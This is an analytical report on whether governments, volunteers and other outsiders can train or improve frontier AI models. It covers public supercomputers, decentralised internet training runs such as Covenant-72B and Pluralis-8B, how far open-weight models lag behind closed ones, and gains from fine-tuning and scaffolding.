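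In 2021, the Chinese state-backed institute BAAI set a size record with Wu Dao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion total parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. BAAI is now better known for datasets, tests and models for search. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also government-backed, released Intern-S1 in July 2025. The lab started from an Alibaba model and trained it on 5 trillion more tokens, half of them scientific. With 28 billion parameters active per token, this additional training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Ai2 used for Olmo 3 32B. Companies have built China's leading general models.

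### What one public machine could train

These projects are small partly because each gets only a fraction of a public machine. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Suppose its operators devoted all of them to one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and reached 40% of peak speed:

44,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 20 times as much as Apertus 1.5 used, but less than a third of Grok 4's total and perhaps a seventh of what the largest runs of 2026 used. The calculation is generous, because El Capitan's main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons, and its users would have to give it up for more than three months. Adapting training software to AMD's chips would also take time.

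Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and would reach 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. All of JUPITER's chips could supply OpenEuroLLM's 10 million chip-hours in 17 days. Devoting existing equipment to one project would therefore give Europe a much larger public model within months, though not a frontier one. Every other user would lose computing time, which is why public computing centres normally divide it among many projects.

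### The case for public AI

Tan and colleagues want governments to do more than lend out supercomputers. In a paper subtitled "If open source is to win, it must go public", they argue that free weights don't give most people usable AI. Somebody has to update the model, collect feedback to improve it and pay for the chips it runs on. Companies that do this for free can stop, as Alibaba did in April 2026 when it withdrew the free version of its programming tool, Qwen Code.

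They propose public funding for every stage, including post-training and running finished models, under institutions that answer to the public. Some of this exists on a small scale. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, offers free access to Apertus using computing power donated from several countries. The US National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers study the inner workings of large open-weight models without buying the hardware to run them.

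LAION, a nonprofit that started as a volunteer community, offers evidence that public machines can support leading work. It used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train models that connect text with images and sounds, and these matched or beat similar company models when they were released. People downloaded its sound model, CLAP, 14 million times a month in early 2026, compared with 6 million for one of Meta's popular small Llama models and 170,000 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. But the LAION models do a narrower job and need far less compute than a frontier assistant, and downloads measure use rather than capability.

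Critics doubt that governments would spend the money well. Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects have often been slow and badly managed, and that attracting talent is difficult. They reply that well-run public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. On cost, they propose attaching public aims to what governments already spend on AI, rather than taking money from other priorities.

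That reply works better for access than for frontier training. Government departments buy AI services because they need them, so most of that money isn't free to pay for a new model. Hubble reached orbit in 1990, about seven years later than first planned and with a faulty mirror that astronauts had to correct. Astronomers could wait because the stars hadn't changed and no company was launching better telescopes in the meantime. AI companies release better models every few months, so a model that arrived seven years late would no longer be at the frontier.

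Several of the authors work on public AI projects, and one receives funding from OpenEuroLLM, yet they call that project's models "still unremarkable" beside leading open-weight ones. They present the project as evidence that public institutions can keep an open project going. Some European researchers have proposed pooling national efforts in a "CERN for AI", after the shared physics laboratory near Geneva, or an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker. Either could stop resources from being split among national projects. The member states would first have to agree on where to put the machines, whom to hire and which languages to prioritize.

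### Could a state reach the frontier if it chose to pay?

As a rough estimate, a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, on the scale of the largest runs of 2026, would take about 290,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed. The developer would also need computing power for experiments. If final training runs use 10–23% of all research compute, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the developer would need between 350,000 and 820,000 H100-equivalents for a full year.

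At the end of 2025, each gigawatt of OpenAI's data-centre capacity provided computing power equivalent to about 900,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. On those figures, a state would have to invest between $15 billion and $35 billion, not counting researchers' pay. Newer chips would lower the total, but it would rise quickly if the state had to keep growing its capacity as fast as the companies do.

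The NSF's whole budget was $9 billion in 2024, so no ordinary science agency could afford a frontier programme. But the US government spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, and could afford one if it considered it a matter of national security. China could too, and so could the European Union if its members shared the cost.

Building a frontier-scale machine quickly enough is harder than paying for it. The European agency in charge of JUPITER signed the contract for it in October 2023, and the machine opened in September 2025. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 25-fold in two years, so a machine designed for today's frontier would be far behind when it opened. Companies can build much faster. Colossus 2 had no working AI chips at the end of February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by mid-October, according to Epoch AI's records.

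A government could save time by renting chips, as Abu Dhabi did, or by having a company build a machine for it. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory. If each chip runs at 40% of its peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, Solstice could perform 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is more than Grok 4's training took and close to the estimates for the largest models of 2026. A European gigafactory with the same number of similar chips could do as much. Both machines would be shared, so one project would again need priority over all the others.

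A government frontier programme could avoid civil service salaries by employing staff through a contractor, as at Livermore, so pay is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Finding experienced staff would be much harder, because few people have run training on hundreds of thousands of chips, and nearly all of them work for companies. The government would also need private training data and tested post-training methods, which it could buy or develop only with those people's help.

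China's government has more power to direct companies and researchers, but Chinese owners together had only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and American export controls limit what they can buy. The US government is therefore the most likely to succeed. With Solstice or rented chips and a team recruited from the leading labs, it could plausibly train a model near the frontier within about two years. Staying there would mean spending tens of billions of dollars again every few years, and none of the public programmes described here has a budget that large.

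## Can volunteers pool enough computing power over the internet?

People who can't buy or rent a frontier-scale machine might assemble one from chips that others already own. SETI@home pooled spare home computers in the way Benkler described. Each computer could analyse a piece of the radio recordings on its own, whereas computers training one model have to keep exchanging results.

### Why training needs fast links

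In the usual method, data parallelism, each machine holds a copy of the model, processes a different part of a batch of text, and computes a correction for every weight. The machines then average their corrections and make the same change to every copy before starting the next batch. Each machine's set of corrections is as large as the model, and a long run involves hundreds of thousands of exchanges.

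Engineers design data centres around this traffic. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens, while a typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, thousands of times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over such connections. DeepSeek's model read 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per number, each update would take:

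2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The 2 covers sending and receiving. At 8 days each, the 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

The machines also have to wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop them all. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a purpose-built cluster, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), and home computers drop out far more often than the machines in such a cluster.

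### How participants can communicate less

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. Then they pool their progress, which *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) writes as:

shared correction = average of (weights before − weights after)

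Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two participants move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The average correction is 0.07, so simple averaging gives a new weight of 0.93. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the earlier corrections and improves the result. Everyone then starts again from the new weights. In DiLoCo's experiments, participants could take 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

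Participants can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which they sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each message was therefore about 146 times smaller. Participants kept a record of what they had left out and added most of it to their next correction, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. They exchanged corrections every 30 steps, which made total traffic over 4,000 times smaller than sending full corrections after every step. A round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes another saving, in which participants send different parts of the model in turn while training continues.

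These savings make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates from one set of experiments that going from one participant to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre. This figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments and may be too high. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which reports the experiments, found that the penalty shrank as models grew. With two copies, models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters did slightly better than with ordinary training.

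DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, a 671-billion-parameter model takes up 1.3 terabytes, while a good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The startup Pluralis Research instead gives each participant a few of the model's layers. Participants then have to send each other data for every piece of text, so Pluralis designs the model to make those messages about 100 times smaller. This approach suits larger models, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the data sent between layers but quadruples the computation.

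### The largest runs so far

The table shows the main attempts to pretrain language models over the internet. Where the developers gave no compute total, the estimate is again 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
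| Protocol Model 8B (2025) | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ | – |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI, on Bittensor | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Macrocosmos, on Bittensor | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | – |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | – |
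| Teutonic-I (August 2026) | Bittensor's Subnet 3 | 8.6 billion | No common total | 75.3% |

Startups or token networks organised all seven. Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, and divides its work among "subnets", each with its own task.

Covenant-72B used the most compute of any run with a known total. With a little over half the training compute, it matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6% on MMLU in the same tests. Some of that saving probably comes from better training text, since Llama 2 dates from July 2023. Covenant-72B arrived 32 months later, so it was much further behind commercial labs than the best university and nonprofit models were. *ImportAI 449* describes it as a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. At $3 per H100-hour, its pretraining would have cost about $1 million in a data centre.

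Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, despite using several times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. But this result comes from Lidin and colleagues, who were presenting a competing model and tested a checkpoint from Consilience's first run. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 did about as well as a Qwen model trained with similar compute around the same time. Training over the internet evidently doesn't have to ruin a model, but success depends a lot on the training recipe.

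Orion-100B has the most parameters but by far the least training. Macrocosmos rented 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a test of whether the system works and reports that it trained at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one place.

Teutonic-I, from Bittensor's Subnet 3, has the best scores, but its contributors didn't train together. Each "miner" took the current best model, trained it privately with any data and hardware, and submitted the result. A challenger replaced the champion if it was clearly better at predicting a fresh sample of text. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the contest had 2,163 duels and 203 changes of champion in 70 days. Miners don't need fast links between them, but the losers' computing is wasted, and each miner must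 be able to train the whole model alone. The scores call for some caution because nobody had reproduced them when Dendrite Holdings published the model, and it did not document whether test questions had leaked into the training data. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* had reported much larger plans for the same subnet.

Post-training by reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate machines because most of the computing goes into writing trial answers, which each machine can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. However, the company trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

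### How many of the contributors were volunteers

True volunteer runs have been small. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early one that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken more than three months on eight V100s, an older data-centre chip. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz. Participants earned tokens for contributing. At least 70 took part over the whole run, with an average of 17 contributing at a time.

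Pluralis-8B came closer to a community effort. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, outsiders connected 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, to train the model on 500 billion tokens. Demand exceeded the 60 places available at any one time, and 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join got in. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data centre full of H100s would have, and its training loss ended only slightly above that of a data-centre run. The loss comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because both runs used the same compressed design and any quality lost to compression doesn't show up.

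Pluralis still supplied much of the computing power. It kept the first and last stages of the model on its own machines, which had 30% of the total capacity, and ran about a quarter of the machines in the middle stages. If its middle-stage machines were as fast as the contributors', Pluralis provided nearly half of the total capacity. Many of the contributors' machines don't look like home computers. Half had more than 500 gigabytes of RAM, which is normal in a rented server but very unusual in a gaming PC.

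The network was also small by data-centre standards. Its chips had a combined peak speed equal to that of about 40 H100s. At $3 an hour per H100, a company could have bought the same amount of training for about $64,000.

### Epoch AI's forecast and the runs of 2026

In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet was probably feasible at frontier scale, and that finding enough chips would be harder. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as Grok 4. But their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier models grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought the networks could expand 30- to 3,000-fold, which would sustain the fast growth for three to six years, but that decentralised runs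 were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

Epoch AI's trend of 20-fold growth a year would have produced a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already in training when Epoch AI made its forecast, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, within the range Epoch AI had given for the earlier runs. The record grew about fivefold a year from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, no faster than the frontier. The later runs with known totals were much smaller. Teutonic-I might be an exception, but its miners would have had to process more than 9 trillion tokens in total to match Covenant-72B. The evidence so far points to slower growth than Epoch AI's trend, though it covers only one year and few runs.

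Grok 4 therefore still used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the largest runs of 2026 used about 2,000 times as much if they reached 10²⁷ FLOP. The gap may be smaller for some other leading models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. That limit is still 200 times what Covenant-72B used. A reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

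### What Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest

To judge how large a network could become, Epoch AI looked at two that had attracted enormous amounts of hardware. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate the movements of proteins, which helps researchers look for drugs. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, that would come to:

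2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and a fiftieth of the estimate for the largest training runs of 2026. Reaching this total would require the peak to last for 100 days and every operation to be useful. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies a sixfold penalty for 10,000 participants, which would leave about half the effective compute used to train the Swiss Apertus 1.5.

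Home hardware has improved since then, so the number of machines is also worth comparing. The hundred or so machines in the Pluralis run each averaged about 9 × 10¹³ useful operations a second. At that rate, completing 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 1.3 million machines running day and night, assuming that adding machines didn't make each one less efficient. SETI@home had more volunteers than that, but they could join with an ordinary computer, while Pluralis required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 80 gigabytes of system memory.

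Folding@home reached its peak in the spring of 2020, when people rushed to help with coronavirus research. They had an urgent public purpose, needed no special equipment, and mostly paid only for electricity. A project to train an open medical model might appeal to the same people. A million of them seem less likely to volunteer for a general assistant that is worse than the ones companies offer free. Running a 450-watt graphics card for 100 days would also cost each volunteer about $160 in electricity (1,080 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents each), or over $200 million for 1.3 million volunteers.

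Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will provide when a network pays them. Its "miners" earn new coins and transaction fees by competing to solve numerical puzzles that secure the record of payments. Epoch AI values their machines and buildings at about $30 billion, based on a cost of $30 million for each of roughly 943 units of capacity. These machines can't train AI because their chips do only one kind of calculation. But the same money would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, which Epoch AI estimates could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

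Bittensor has brought this motive into AI, but paying for training is harder because contributions are more difficult to verify than Bitcoin solutions, which anyone can check almost instantly. For Covenant-72B, the network's software measured whether a contribution improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. To catch people who copied someone else's work, it also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Such checks are fallible, and open networks attract cheats. When Macrocosmos opened an earlier training network to the public in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately.

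Payment in tokens also depends on the token's value and on the people who control it. A month after releasing its model, Covenant AI left Bittensor, saying that the co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the supposedly decentralised network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% before recovering some of the loss. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, also accused Steeves of stopping the token payments that were his team's income, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained.

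In the long run, someone has to want the model enough to pay for it. Pluralis plans to train models whose complete weights no participant ever holds, so that the contributors jointly own a model they can charge others to use. That could give people a reason to invest, but nobody could download such a model, and a network that sold access to it would be a commercial lab owned by its contributors. Bitcoin's $30 billion is therefore better evidence of how much this new kind of company could raise than of how much volunteers would give.

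### Google uses the same methods

Large companies can use low-communication training too, and they start with far more chips. In April 2026 Google announced Decoupled DiLoCo, which splits a training run among several groups of chips. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, without waiting for slow or failed groups. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions this way, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The regions were linked at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is ordinary between data centres but at least 30 times a typical home upload speed.

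In simulations with eight data centres, the new method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. With frequent hardware failures, chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 27% under the usual method. Google's Gemma 4 models performed almost as well when trained this way, averaging 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% when trained conventionally.

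Companies can also link their sites with their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Better methods for training across distant sites therefore raise the limit on computing power for companies as well as for outsiders.

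Decentralised training methods may also make chips harder for outsiders to borrow. Epoch AI is hopeful about decentralised training partly because many of the world's AI chips may be idle for long periods. The leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but most of the rest belongs to companies that can rent it out. Google's experiments also mixed two generations of its own chips in one run without losing quality. The chips outsiders could most likely get cheaply were old or badly placed ones, and their owners now have a way to use them.

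## What can outsiders add to models that companies have released?

People who can't get enough chips to train a leading model can start from one a company has already trained. They can download an open-weight model and change it, or rent a closed model and build software around it. Either way, the result depends heavily on the model they start from.

Companies make all the leading open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo first among the American models. The other main developers in China are Z.ai (which makes GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google publishes the smaller Gemma models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index in September were closed and the next four were open.

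### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models trail the leading models by an average of four months, according to the best-known estimate, from Epoch AI. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better than it. An earlier calculation for 2023 to 2025 gave an average of three months.

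"Clearly better" matters here because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is probably close enough to count as matching the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. If Epoch AI had required a higher score, the average delay would have been six months.

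Raschka applied the stricter rule to a different index, from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3, because the delay grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released.

In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) drew a trend line through the delays on another Artificial Analysis index, and it reached zero on December 3, the day of Raschka's comparison. But Dborin also reported that the average delay across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months, which is a good reason to doubt the forecast.

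Open-weight models trail closed models by longer on tests that developers can't see. A comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each target score, with targets usually set five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several targets in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached them in January 2025, a delay of 4.3 months. In 2026 the delay was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

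Kimi K3.1 Pro showed the same pattern in Amazon's tests, probably because developers can tune their models to public questions. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and hosting faults can lower the models' scores, so the private figure may be somewhat too high. It is still probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

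### Cyber skills, unreleased models and distillation

Governments pay particular attention to cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in this area, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

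In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this gap as the time from when closed models had similar scores to October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so measuring to its release would give a gap of only four or five months. A later AISI test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also suggests a gap of about five months between Claude Mythos 5 and the release of Kimi's weights.

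How far a model lags behind closed models can depend on the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, and in cyber ability to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

These comparisons mostly leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. If a company uses its best model privately for three months before releasing it, outsiders are three months further behind that company than the published figures show.

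Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the delay. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting millions of Claude's answers for this purpose. Distillation improves a model mainly on the kinds of question its developer collects, which may be another reason why these developers' models do better on familiar tests. Because distillation depends on the leaders' models, a short delay doesn't show how quickly the followers would progress alone. If the leaders stopped advancing, the measured delay could fall to zero even as the followers' progress slowed.

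Developers who catch up later also benefit from better methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a developer who reached the same capability four months later would need only 25% to 40% as much compute.

A few months can still make a substantial difference in what a model can do. Mozilla used METR's measurements of task length, the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. It estimated a delay of 4.4 months and found that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months:

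2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, open-weight models can handle tasks of about seven hours. That is still much better than most outsiders could do by pretraining their own model. Non-commercial general models are about a year and a half behind closed models, so a group that starts from a company's open-weight model gains roughly 8 to 14 months.

### What outsiders can change cheaply

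Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or conversations in Polish. One method, low-rank adaptation, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights fixed. For each large table of weights, it trains two thin tables, and the model adds their product to the large one. A table of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million weights, while thin tables of 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000 have 320,000 in total, or 0.32% as many.

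Outsiders can also write better prompts, connect the model to tools, or let it do more computation before answering. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses these improvements as compute-equivalent gains, the unit Gundlach and colleagues used for training methods.

Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests the resulting model beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

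| Improvement | Gain on selected tests | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20× | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Using a web browser | More than 13× | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9× | None | 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
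| Learning from a stronger model's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The one-time compute needed to improve a model was usually less than 1% of the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One percent of that would cost about $120,000 on H100s at $3 an hour each, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak speed. A university laboratory could afford this, but it would also need enough chips to hold the model and researchers to prepare the examples.

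These gains applied to particular tests. Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions produced an estimated gain of more than 3,900 at that task, but none on many other language tests. The gains are also for models from 2023 and earlier. Companies now train their models to reason and use tools before release, so outsiders can't add the whole gain again.

### What newer measurements show

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also found a gain of about tenfold from companies' early reasoning models on three science and mathematics tests. Most newer studies of outside improvements instead report how much a model's score changes with different scaffolding, the software around it.

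*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three kinds of scaffolding with five company models on everyday research tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. With Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffolding scored 28 percentage points higher than the worst on the harder tasks, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. With GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The simplest scaffolding also had a different set of tools, which may account for some of the gap. Starace is an independent researcher, so the study shows that one person can measure and improve a company model's performance.

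More elaborate scaffolding doesn't always help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested models on machine-learning competitions. The largest improvement came from letting a model read files and run code itself, rather than only write code for another program to run. A single long session earned a medal on 55.7% of 14 tasks, compared with 33.3% when three copies of the model worked at once and could message each other. The single-session design also matched or beat four specialised systems with every leading model tested, though one of those systems was slightly ahead with the smaller Gemma 4.

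As companies train models to work independently, outsiders may gain less from controlling each step of their work. But the most capable Anthropic model that Starace tested gained the most from structured scaffolding on the harder tasks, so the benefit probably depends on the task.

Scaffolding often helps partly because the model does more computation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), agents that had to stop and report their difficulties did better on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but also used more computation. The extra computation may have caused the improvement, or better agents may have survived longer and therefore used more.

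Extra attempts are most useful when software can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time would solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts 88% of the time. Real attempts often repeat the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller. Recognising the best answer can also be hard. When Brilliantov and colleagues let an agent make separate attempts, the submission it chose ranked nearly seven percentile points below the best one it had produced.

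The starting model also limits what fine-tuning can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best performance developers reach after post-training rises steadily with pretraining compute. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests a reason to be careful about crediting these gains to the fine-tuner. Post-training may give a model a new ability or make it more reliable at something it could already do occasionally, and a higher score alone doesn't show which happened.

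### OpenClaw, Karpathy's experiments and rebuilt games

The programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw, an open source agent that runs on a user's computer, in November 2025. It takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and can work with files, websites and email. It became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub early in 2026. Steinberger and other contributors built the connections to apps, the memory files and the system that starts the agent when it has scheduled work. The language model interprets requests, plans the steps and writes any code needed. Most users paid a company for access to the model, though OpenClaw can also use one running locally.

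OpenClaw therefore made existing ability much easier to use, without making the underlying model more capable. That is still a contribution, since a model that can plan a trip is more useful if it can access the traveller's calendar. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the project moved towards an independent foundation.

Andrej Karpathy's automated research experiments improved model training itself. In March 2026 he published a small program that lets an AI agent edit training code, run it for five minutes on one chip and keep the change if the model predicts unseen text better. He reported that an agent tried roughly 700 changes over about two days and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

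Karpathy wrote the original training code, chose the measure of success and made each experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A company's model proposed and programmed the changes. The result is a more efficient way to train a very small model. It doesn't show that one person with a few chips could improve a frontier model by 11%.

Hobbyists who rebuild games have an even better automatic test. A published game contains machine code, which is very hard to read. The hobbyists write new source code, compile it with the original developers' tools, and check whether the result matches the original machine code exactly. Volunteers finished rebuilding *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* this way in 2021, after about two years. By 2026, hobbyists were giving much of this work to AI agents, which can work through a game function by function until the output matches.

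The models write most of the code here, but the community had already worked out which compilers the games used, divided the programs into separate functions and built software to compare the results. It had also finished examples for the agents to learn from. A newcomer with the same model but none of these tools would progress much more slowly. The original developers deserve credit too, since the aim is to recover a program they wrote.

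One way to separate the contributions in such projects is to change the model and its surrounding software one at a time. *FrontierFinance* (2026) did this for financial research and found that the software affected both performance and cost more than the choice of model did. However, the models it compared were all fairly strong. Kimi K3 solved 46.4% of the test and the best closed model 49.2%, so switching between them could make little difference. With a model from 2020, the same software would have been almost useless.

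### Common Crawl, Wikipedia and Mathlib

Outsiders also supply some of the data that companies use to train models. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-3, 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens it collected after filtering came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, which provided 60% of the text used in training. Wikipedia provided 3 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the collection, but OpenAI made it 3% of the training text because it considered Wikipedia high quality.

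Those percentages don't measure how much capability each source produced. Millions of people, many of them writing for companies, wrote the pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl collected and stored. OpenAI then removed low-quality and duplicate text and paid for the training. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote, corrected and organised its articles, so more of the credit for that source belongs to outsiders.

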